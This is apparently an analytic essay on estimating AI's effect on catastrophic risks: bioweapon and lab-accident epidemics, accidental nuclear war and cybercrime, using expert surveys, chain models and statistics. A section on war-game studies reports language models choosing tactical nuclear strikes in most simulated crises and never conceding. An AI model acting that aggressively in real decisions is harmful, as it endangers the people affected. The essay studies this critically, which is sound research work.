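| 100% | 18% |

At 80% coverage, screening stops 56% of the attackers who place an order. To stop 80% of all attackers, it would also have to deter a little over half of them from ordering.

IFP's main evidence for deterrence comes from car theft. When American cities introduced LoJack, a hidden tracking device, thefts fell sharply although fewer than 2% of cars had one. Thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected, and attackers may be unsure which synthetic DNA companies screen orders. But most car thieves want money and can get it in other ways, while someone planning mass murder may accept more risk. The comparison also fits poorly with IFP's model, in which low coverage achieves almost nothing. Researchers also can't measure deterrence directly, because there are no known cases of anyone using synthetic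 DNA to build a bioweapon.

RAND's analysis gives some idea of how much the choice of law matters. It estimates the average annual net benefit of three possible EU policies over ten years, counting harm avoided from both accidents and deliberate misuse. The estimates are €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for screening tied to EU research funding, and €4.6 billion for compulsory screening. The new American policy most resembles the second option, which achieves about a quarter of the benefit of the third. The proportions may differ in the United States, and RAND warns that the results are sensitive to assumptions about how well screening works and how many companies comply. The RAND and IFP studies are also not fully independent of each other, because Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for RAND's and employs the people who wrote IFP's.

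Advances in AI could also make the two safeguards fail together. Monrad and colleagues (2026) write in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many screening methods inadequate until someone updates them. Someone who gets past a model's safeguards might then find it easier to get past screening. If screening stopped only 50% of the people who got past the model's safeguards, instead of 80%, the share who got past both would rise from 4% to 10%.

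### AI's help to defenders

AI can also strengthen screening. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on customers cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. Cost is one reason smaller companies don't screen, so cheaper checks could raise coverage. Developers are also building AI tools that assess what a sequence might do, instead of only comparing it with known pathogens.

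Other defences work after a release. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, response and attribution, which means identifying who was responsible, as parts of one strategy, and includes AI among the means of recovery. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* notes that better DNA synthesis and automated laboratories help scientists develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, but also make dangerous research cheaper and easier. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that these benefits deserve at least as much attention as the threat.

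On Righetti's figures, if AI made epidemics less deadly but did not prevent any, it would have to cut the deaths in each one by about 86% to bring expected deaths in his AI case back from 14,000 a year to the baseline of 2,000. That seems unlikely in the next few years. IFP expects new defences to take years to develop and deploy even with AI's help, and notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage. Better vaccines would also save people from natural pandemics, so AI could reduce total deaths from pandemics while increasing deaths from the ones people cause.

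None of these estimates isolates this net effect. Righetti's sevenfold rise in risk includes AI's help to attackers but not to defenders. RAND's €4.6 billion is the value of screening, not of AI. The experts who gave 1.25% may have allowed for faster vaccines and better detection, which would make their answer a net figure, but we can't tell from the median how much they subtracted. A future survey could measure this by asking for two forecasts, one in which AI improves defences as expected and one in which defences stay as they are today.

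## Estimating accidents

A scientist who infects herself by mistake has no wish to harm anyone, and she already has the skills and equipment that an attacker would need to acquire. Righetti's model therefore can't be used for accidents. The number of accidental epidemics depends on three other quantities:

expected epidemics per year = amount of risky work × accidents per unit of work × chance that an accident spreads

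The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% estimate covers both accidents and attacks, so it doesn't show how much accidents contribute. Researchers have estimated the risk of accidents alone for one kind of work, experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals, but their estimates differ by a factor of millions.

### The influenza dispute

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how to estimate the risk. American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four accidental infections in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Published models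 put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5% and 60%, so the risk of a pandemic per laboratory-year is

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% at the low end

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% at the high end

They estimated that the pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a slip for about 20 million, because their inputs (24% of seven billion people infected, 1% of whom die) give 17 million.

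Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam does this kind of research, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same American records and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows how he got to this figure from the high end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

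| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (none, which he treats as fewer than one) | 4 | American records |
| Counts people instead of laboratories, with ten people in his own | 3.4 | American records |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Vaccine studies |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Drug studies |
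| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one at most |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |
| All changes together | about 40 million | |

The first change matters less than it seems. By the rule of three, finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, not far below the original 0.2%. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) made this point in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, and called the factors of 10 for extra precautions and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Many workers in the American laboratories also had vaccines and prompt treatment, so dividing the American rate by the benefit of these measures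 counts part of that benefit twice.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the protections fail independently, but antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. In Fouchier's calculation, these two protections together divide the risk by 500, but they would divide it by only about ten if one exposure in ten went unnoticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment, wrongly believing it was safe. The first laboratory's equipment, however good, could not protect people in the laboratory that received the material.

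Fouchier's laboratory is probably safer than the average one in the American records, but nothing in the data supports a factor of 40 million. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, guessed that a laboratory with rigorous precautions might have a tenth of the American infection rate. He calculated that the chance of at least one escape from 30 such laboratories over ten years is 45% at the American rate, 5.8% at a tenth of that rate and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time”*, objected that Klotz gave no scientific justification for how to adjust the numbers for safety measures. Klotz indeed gave none, but Fouchier's own factor of ten was also a guess.

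The baseline depends on whose rate is used. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, thirty laboratories would have a 0.3% to 3.6% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Even the low end equals the experts' median estimate for all human-caused epidemics. At Fouchier's rate, the same laboratories would have about a one in a billion chance each year.

### Gryphon's estimate

The US National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of this research. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, describes the draft report's calculation for seasonal influenza. In that calculation, a laboratory infection has a 2% chance of causing a local outbreak, and a local outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic, so each infection has a 0.4% chance of starting a pandemic. Gryphon knew of no infections in about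 100 laboratories over 20 years. It calculated that if three had gone unnoticed, these laboratories would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years, or a 0.02% to 0.13% chance per year.

Klotz argued that one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, which would make the 0.4% about 50 times too low. This argument is unconvincing as stated, because a pandemic that begins with one person still has to grow through a local outbreak. But 2% could be far too low for a virus to which few people are immune. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a virus like the original strain of COVID-19 and found that 42% of single infections led to outbreaks of at least 50 people.

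*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives Gryphon's range for accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens as 0.002% to 0.1% a year. It assumes that a quarter of such research is done in the United States, which would make the worldwide risk 0.008% to 0.4% a year. However, two members of Gryphon's team have since written that missing data forced them to give a relative measure of risk instead of an absolute one, so quoting the percentages goes beyond what the researchers claimed.

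In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), the same two researchers, Ritterson and Casagrande, report that human error dominated their results, but that they found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians. They took most of their rates from aerospace and nuclear power. They add that the United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory incidents, or even of how many high-containment laboratories were operating.

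### How AI could change the risk

None of these estimates includes the effects of AI, which could raise or lower each of the three quantities.

AI that plans experiments and drafts grant applications could increase the amount of risky work that laboratories do. It could also reduce the need for that work if computer predictions replaced some experiments on live viruses. Only work with pathogens that can spread between people matters for this estimate, so a large increase in AI-assisted cancer research would add almost nothing to it.

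The accident rate could rise if AI lets less experienced people do work that used to require a specialist. A chatbot usually can't see a trainee's bad habits the way a supervisor can, because it has only what the trainee tells it. Chatbots can also give bad instructions, as in the Los Alamos pilot. But AI could also prevent mistakes. In Gryphon's analysis, a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. A system that guided staff through the right response would address the more likely of these two failures.

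Automated laboratories could change two of the quantities. Robots reduce the time people spend near a pathogen, though people still have to clean and repair the machines. Robots also make it practical to run many more experiments.

Closer monitoring of laboratory workers could reduce the chance that an accident spreads. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, testing workers once a week cut the chance of an outbreak from 42% to between 20% and 30%, depending on how sensitive the tests were and how quickly infected workers isolated. Laboratories could run these tests without AI, though AI might help them notice an exposure sooner.

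As an illustration, if AI doubles the amount of risky work and less experienced staff have 50% more accidents per experiment, the risk triples. If automation then halves the accident rate and weekly testing has the smaller of the two benefits, the final risk is about 7% higher than at the start. With the larger benefit, it is nearly 30% lower. Only the figures for testing come from a model and the rest are assumed, so it is unknown whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall.

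The size of the effect also depends on how much of the baseline comes from accidents. If accidents account for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points in the experts' baseline, tripling the accident risk would add 0.2 points, a sixth of the 1.2-point rise in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey.

### What laboratories would have to record

The accident estimates don't use any data on AI comparable to Active Site's trial, and the American infection records they use end in 2010, long before today's chatbots.

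Infections are too rare to study by counting them in a trial. By the formula used earlier for uplift trials, detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% per laboratory-year would take about 11,700 laboratory-years with AI and as many without it. Each group would need more than five times as many laboratory-years as the entire American record that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

Near misses, such as spills that infect nobody, are much more common. If laboratories averaged one a year and AI doubled that, about 24 laboratory-years in each group would be enough to detect the increase. Each report would need to give the hours worked with live pathogens, because a laboratory that did more work would have more near misses even if its work were no riskier. It would also need to give the worker's experience, whether AI had planned, advised on or carried out the work, and how quickly anybody noticed the problem.

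Ritterson and Casagrande want a national no-fault system for reporting laboratory incidents and near misses, modelled on the one in aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a shared reporting system, and accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s, though other improvements surely contributed. A similar system for laboratories would have to account for AI that is good at spotting near misses, because the additional reports could make a laboratory look more dangerous even if the AI was making it safer.

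Near misses are also only a proxy for serious accidents, because AI might prevent many small spills and still give bad advice in the rare emergency that matters most. Researchers could test this by staging emergencies with harmless materials and comparing how people respond with and without AI.

### Nuclear war by mistake

The probability of an accidental nuclear war also has three components: how often false alarms or misunderstandings occur, how likely leaders are to believe one, and how likely they are then to use nuclear weapons. As with epidemics, 80 years without such a war rules out only risks above about 3.7% a year.

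The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses unclassified information to review ways of estimating these risks. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* lists the main approaches as formal models, scenarios, war games and surveys, each with limitations.

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the risk that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. That event could begin with a deliberate attack or a mistake, so the overall forecast can't serve as an estimate of the risk from accidents. Respondents also estimated how much a secure crisis-communication network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk. The median estimate was 25%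 among experts and 15% among superforecasters (Open Nuclear Network, 2024). Such a network would mainly prevent misunderstandings, so respondents apparently attributed a substantial part of the risk to misunderstandings.

Even excellent forecasters can disagree enormously about nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight of them estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London within a month, with answers from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. If one such panel estimated the risk with AI and another estimated it without, comparing them could easily miss a doubling caused by AI, so a survey would need to ask each forecaster for both estimates.

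AI could help officers recognise a false alarm, or it could make a false alarm more convincing and leave leaders less time to question it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) says the barriers to putting AI into nuclear command systems are falling significantly. This makes it more urgent to study both effects, but it doesn't show which will be larger.

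### Language models in war games

In the most detailed recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

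| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both the simulated accident turned an already extreme choice into all-out war. Gemini's single case was deliberate. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a model that seems cautious in one test may not be cautious in another. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change.)

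These percentages can't be used to estimate the chance of accidental war, because Payne chose how often accidents happened and gave one side a leader with a taste for risk. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. There were no human players, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English and asks whether models might be more restrained in other languages.

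An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, it found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But the study didn't measure how AI changes people's decisions, as an uplift trial would. A leader might ignore an aggressive model, or trust a cautious one too much.

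In a closer equivalent, researchers would give experienced officers a series of simulated warnings, some of them false alarms, and provide AI assistance to a random half of the officers. They would record how often each group believed a false alarm, how often it dismissed a real attack and how long it took to decide. If AI cut the share of false alarms that officers believed from 8% to 4%, detecting the change would take about 550 false alarms in each group, or more if a few officers made most of the mistakes. To convert the result into an annual probability, researchers would also need to know how many serious false alarms occur each year, and governments keep much of that information secret.

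## Testing the method on cyberattacks

Researchers can check at least part of a risk model's estimate for cybercrime against recorded losses, whereas epidemic and nuclear risks have no long run of outcomes for comparison. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Other organisations count ransoms, break-ins and recovery costs.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose cyberattacks as the first use of their method partly because predictions about them can be checked against yearly losses. They note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't rise, people can find out what went wrong.

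### The six steps

The method begins with a choice of scenarios, each made up of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Analysts then split each scenario into four quantities:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Next they estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. They pick indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how the quantities would change if AI reached a given score. Finally, a simulation combines the answers. The structure resembles Righetti's model of epidemics, but it has a separate term for the number of attempts because a criminal gang may attack hundreds of times a year.

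The same team, based at the non-profit SaferAI, applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs. The team kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so an average over the nine would probably overstate AI's effect on cybercrime in general.

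### A ransomware gang without AI

In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom. No register of such gangs exists, so Murray and colleagues started from an estimated 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by someone else. They assumed that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of the gangs attack companies this small, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt files, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range of 1 to 40.

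They used three methods to estimate how many attacks a gang attempts each year. A gang's staff would have time for about 150, while past successes implied 350 and the income needed to keep a gang together implied 400. They settled on 200. They calculated the two higher figures by assuming that about one attack in ten succeeds, so the estimates of attempts and of success are not independent.

An attack has nine uncertain steps, with chances of success between 50% and 90%, which multiply to 6.4%. About 30% of victims then pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack, and recovery costs another $650,000. The annual loss is

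10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million

(The report rounds the damage down and gets $102 million.)

Part of this can be checked against real payments. In the model, the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned as much per head, ransoms worldwide would total $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. No model of deliberate epidemics has passed even this sort of check.

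The check is still lenient. Ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, and their total can look right even when its components are wrong by a factor of two or three. A gang with twice the attempts and half the success rate would earn the same. The sources in the report also suggest three or four successful attacks per person each year, or 30 to 40 for a gang of ten, while the model gives 13.

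### Adding AI

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on this scenario, and nine accepted. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, discussed the answers with the others and then estimated again. An AI's level depended on the hardest task it could solve on one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark is a good guide to every quantity. For example, the experts had to use an AI's performance on Cybench to estimate how it would affect a victim's willingness to pay, although Cybench doesn't test negotiation.

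The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success. Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI's technical ability. Several thought the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted, since the LockBit group had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old code.

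For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts. Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, so we can compare their estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. When all the estimates were multiplied together, the increases in loss predicted by the human experts were much larger than those predicted by the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

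The report gives detailed values only for the simulated experts. The results below come from multiplying those experts' most likely values by hand, with the four easiest steps left at the baseline because nobody re-estimated them.

| | Negligible AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
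| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Annual loss | $104 million | $245 million | $555 million |

The loss rises 2.4-fold with the AI of late 2025 and 5.3-fold in the last column. Both increases would be larger with human experts' values. The last column has become less hypothetical, at least for the quantities tied to Cybench. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the best models solved about 93% of that benchmark by July 2026.

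Murray and colleagues used logarithms to divide the credit among the four quantities. When factors multiply, the logarithms of their gains add up, so each factor's share is the same whatever order the changes come in, unlike in the table for Righetti's model, where the order mattered a good deal. By this measure, the better chance of success accounts for 57% of the rise to $245 million, and the additional gangs for 21%. The shares were quite different in other scenarios, and no single quantity dominated across all nine.

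### What the simulation does to the answer

The simulation draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times across the experts. With the AI of late 2025, the most common result is $103 million a year. This figure is not comparable to the $102 million baseline, so the small gap between them is not evidence that AI makes no difference. When many quantities have lopsided ranges, the most common product can be far below the product of the most likely values. For the chance of success, the simulation's most common value is 1.6%, while the hand calculation gives 10%.

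The simulated losses run from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. The expected loss depends mainly on the upper part of that range, so the way experts describe their uncertainty can matter more than their best guesses. The report estimates the mean of quantities such as the number of gangs with the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of gangs in the baseline is 10, with limits of 1 and 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If an expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12 but gives limits of 5 and 25, the mean falls to 13. AI then appears to reduce the risk, even though the expert raised the most likely number.

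In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state, the estimated expected loss was lower with current AI than in the baseline. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which could also have lowered the estimate. The drop is therefore poor evidence that AI protects large companies.

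### Fitting a model to total losses

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead starts with a worldwide total and divides it among ten kinds of attack. Its baseline is $500 billion a year, from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and also used figures on security spending. The 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline is 30 times the losses reported to the FBI, which exclude victims who didn't file a complaint.

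This evidence fixes the total but not its parts. The paper's own assumptions supply the attempts, success rates and damage for each kind of attack, chosen so that the products add up to $500 billion. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, the baseline is

80 million attempts × 10% × $10,000 = $80 billion

The paper then assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, freely available to the public, would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed:

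16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Across all ten kinds of attack, AI adds $67.9 billion a year, a rise of 14%.

One input comes from a direct test of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had models try to take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The paper uses that 60% as the success rate of additional AI-assisted attacks on large companies. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, but changing the rate doesn't affect the total much. With the two in ten that GPT-5.5 achieved, AI would still add $55.9 billion, compared with $67.9 billion at 60%. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, payment fraud and other simple attacks, and no comparable test supports the increases assumed for these.

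Two other assumptions affect the result more. First, the calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the additional attacks, which assumes that existing criminals would not use AI. If they achieved the same rates on all but the most sophisticated attacks, AI would add about $164 billion in harm. Second, the calculation leaves out AI used for defence. The paper estimates that if defenders' AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm added by simple attacks, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion. These estimates differ by a factor of five, even before accounting for uncertainty about the $500 billion figure.

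### Has cybercrime moved as predicted?

A 14% rise would be hard to see in the existing data. Murray and colleagues collected several measures of ransomware, and some rose while others fell.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Active ransomware groups | 2023 to 2024 | Up 40% |
| Total ransoms paid | 2023 to 2024 | Down 36% |
| Attacks counted by the security firm Check Point | Early 2025 | Up 126% |
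| Average recovery cost in a survey by the security firm Sophos | 2024 to 2025 | Down by almost half |

All of these figures predate the AI of late 2025, so they cannot test the predictions. They do show how much the numbers move for other reasons. If annual losses typically vary by a proportion *s* around a steady level, the number of years of data needed both before and after a change is roughly

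n = 2 × 7.84 × s² / d²

where *d* is the natural logarithm of the change and 7.84 is the factor from the earlier formula for trials.

| Rise in losses | Years needed if losses vary by 10% | Years needed if they vary by 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 10 | about 120 |
| Twofold | 1 | 4 |
| Tenfold | 1 | 1 |

Yearly figures could therefore soon disprove a false prediction of a tenfold rise, and perhaps one of a doubling. They can't yet distinguish the 14% rise in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* from no effect. Even a clear rise might not be due to AI, because police operations, cryptocurrency prices and victims' willingness to report also affect the totals.

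Predictions about particular kinds of attack have a similar problem. The simulated experts expected current AI to help most with phishing. A British government survey in 2025 found that fewer businesses had identified a breach or attack, because fewer small firms had noticed phishing. Perhaps there was less phishing, or better-written messages were harder to recognise. We would need data on how many people were deceived, not just how many noticed, to tell which.

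### How much of a theft to blame on AI

It can also be hard to say how much AI contributed to a single theft. Suppose hackers steal $1 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange after months of preparation, and one of their steps is to hijack an AI tool the exchange had installed.

Investigators who agree on all of these facts might still disagree about how much the tool mattered. One might point out that the other steps needed no AI, while another might doubt that the theft could have worked without the tool.

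A database of AI-enabled crime might record the whole $1 billion, since the thieves used an AI tool. Someone who thinks the thieves would have found another way in would attribute none of the loss to AI. Otherwise, AI's share depends on how much the tool improved their chances. If it raised the chance of success from 20% to 50%, then three-fifths of successful thefts like this one would have failed without it, and AI's share would be about $600 million. But in a real case nobody would have measured either percentage, and investigators couldn't work them out from a single theft.

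A theft like this would also fall outside both models, which estimate what happens when attackers get better AI and use the abilities of that AI as the indicator. Here, the weakness comes from AI that the victim installed. This kind of risk grows as companies give AI tools more access to their systems, and it could grow even if attackers' AI stopped improving.

### From cybercrime to catastrophe

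*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also applies the method to biological attacks but doesn't produce a number, because there are no outcomes that could be used to correct a wrong estimate. For cyberattacks, the paper proposes that developers add safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated network attack at least once under fixed conditions. For biology, it only describes what a comparable rule would need. Experts would have to estimate AI's effect on each step, especially the practical steps that now stop most people, and the rule might apply if the overall chance of success doubled. No published study provides those estimates, so the paper seems right not to set a precise threshold.

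The attempt did expose a weakness in simple chain models. Some steps can be completed in more than one way, and a model that includes only one of them makes success look too unlikely. If there are three independent ways to complete a step and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

This lesson applies to any risk model. So does the finding that experts agree more about an attack's chance of success than about the number of attackers or the amount of damage. In biology, the last two are also the quantities with the least data.

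Success at predicting ordinary cybercrime would not show that a model can predict catastrophes. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attacks that compromise a whole country's systems account for $12 billion of the $500 billion baseline. If these attacks were ten times as frequent as estimated, the total would be $608 billion, still well inside the 90% range, so the total could look right despite the error. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed and that experts find it hard to allow for rare extremes when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling the extremes separately.

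Some predictions about large attacks can be tested. The baseline in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* implies six successful attacks on critical infrastructure each year, with average damage of $3 billion. If attacks happened independently at that rate, the chance of a year without one would be e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so a few years of records could show whether the rate is far too high. A few years would be too short to test Righetti's baseline for epidemics this way, because it implies one event in more than 600 years.

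## Judging whether the result can carry a decision

Nobody can check Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk against events within a lifetime, but governments and AI companies have to choose safeguards now. An estimate too uncertain to show how large a risk is can still be good enough for some decisions, such as whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

### The median and the mean

Righetti's central estimates, 0.15% a year at baseline and 1.0% with AI, are medians, so he considers the true risk as likely to be above them as below. The chance of an epidemic next year is the mean of the possible annual rates, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, 1,000 years at the lower rate would bring one epidemic on average, and 1,000 years at the higher rate would bring 100. That is 101 epidemics in 2,000 years, so the chance for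 next year is about 5%.

To estimate a mean from a published interval, we have to assume a shape for the curve. The usual choice is the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a quantity is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it. Multiplying many independent, uncertain factors tends to produce this shape, so it suits a model like Righetti's. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then for a 90% interval

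σ = ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.29

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

(The 3.29 is there because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle.) The two intervals give

Baseline: σ = ln(1.4/0.02) / 3.29 ≈ 1.29, so the mean is about 2.3 times the median

With AI: σ = ln(13/0.15) / 3.29 ≈ 1.36, so the mean is about 2.5 times the median

The same calculation works for expected deaths, where the intervals are wider and the difference is larger.

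| | Median | 90% interval | Mean of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, baseline | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.35% |
| Annual probability, with AI | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% | 2.5% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 | 58,000 |

Someone who accepts Righetti's intervals should therefore put the chance of an epidemic next year at about 2.5% in the AI case, not 1.0%. The additional deaths are then about 50,000 a year, not 12,000. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, so the cost rises from his published $100 billion a year to more than $430 billion. As a rough check, 2.5% multiplied by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is 62,500, close to the 58,000 in the table.

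Most of this expected harm comes from the upper tail. On the fitted curve for deaths with AI, the highest 5% of values contribute about half of the mean, and the lowest half contribute less than 5%. But the interval stops at the 95th percentile, so about half of the mean depends on an assumption about the curve's shape beyond that point. The tool Righetti gave his reviewers had the same weakness. They entered a low and a high value for each parameter, and by default the software drew a lognormal curve through those two values.

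Some analysts prefer the median for this reason. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He is writing about catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, which is a separate risk, but his argument applies here too. His best estimate is about 1.6%, but he would rather report that the risk is probably below 3%. Righetti's figures likewise give a 75% chance that the true risk in the AI case is below the mean of 2.5%. This is useful when deciding whether to pay for more research, because the research will probably lower the estimate. But it doesn't justify using the median to calculate expected harm, since safeguards are meant partly for the bad outcomes.

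Means can also mislead because they depend on how wide an interval someone gives. The six subject experts who reviewed Righetti's model had a median of 5,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 7,000 with AI. Measured as a ratio, their baseline interval (58 to 237,000) was wider than their interval with AI (500 to 550,000). Fitted curves therefore give means of about 120,000 at baseline and 67,000 with AI, which would imply that AI saves more than 50,000 lives a year. The experts need not believe this, because each limit is the median of six answers and the limits may come from different people. A survey can avoid the problem by calculating a mean for each respondent and then combining the means.

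### A range for the ratio

The intervals for Righetti's two cases overlap, but the cases share most of their inputs, and errors in the shared inputs cancel when one result is divided by the other. The interval for the ratio should therefore be calculated separately.

How wide it should be depends on the correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two results. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio is

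s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The table uses the two values of σ calculated above and a central ratio of 6.7, which is 1.0% divided by 0.15%.

| Correlation between the two results | 90% interval for the ratio | Chance that AI lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 to 145 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1.7 to 27 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 3.3 to 13 | below 0.1% |

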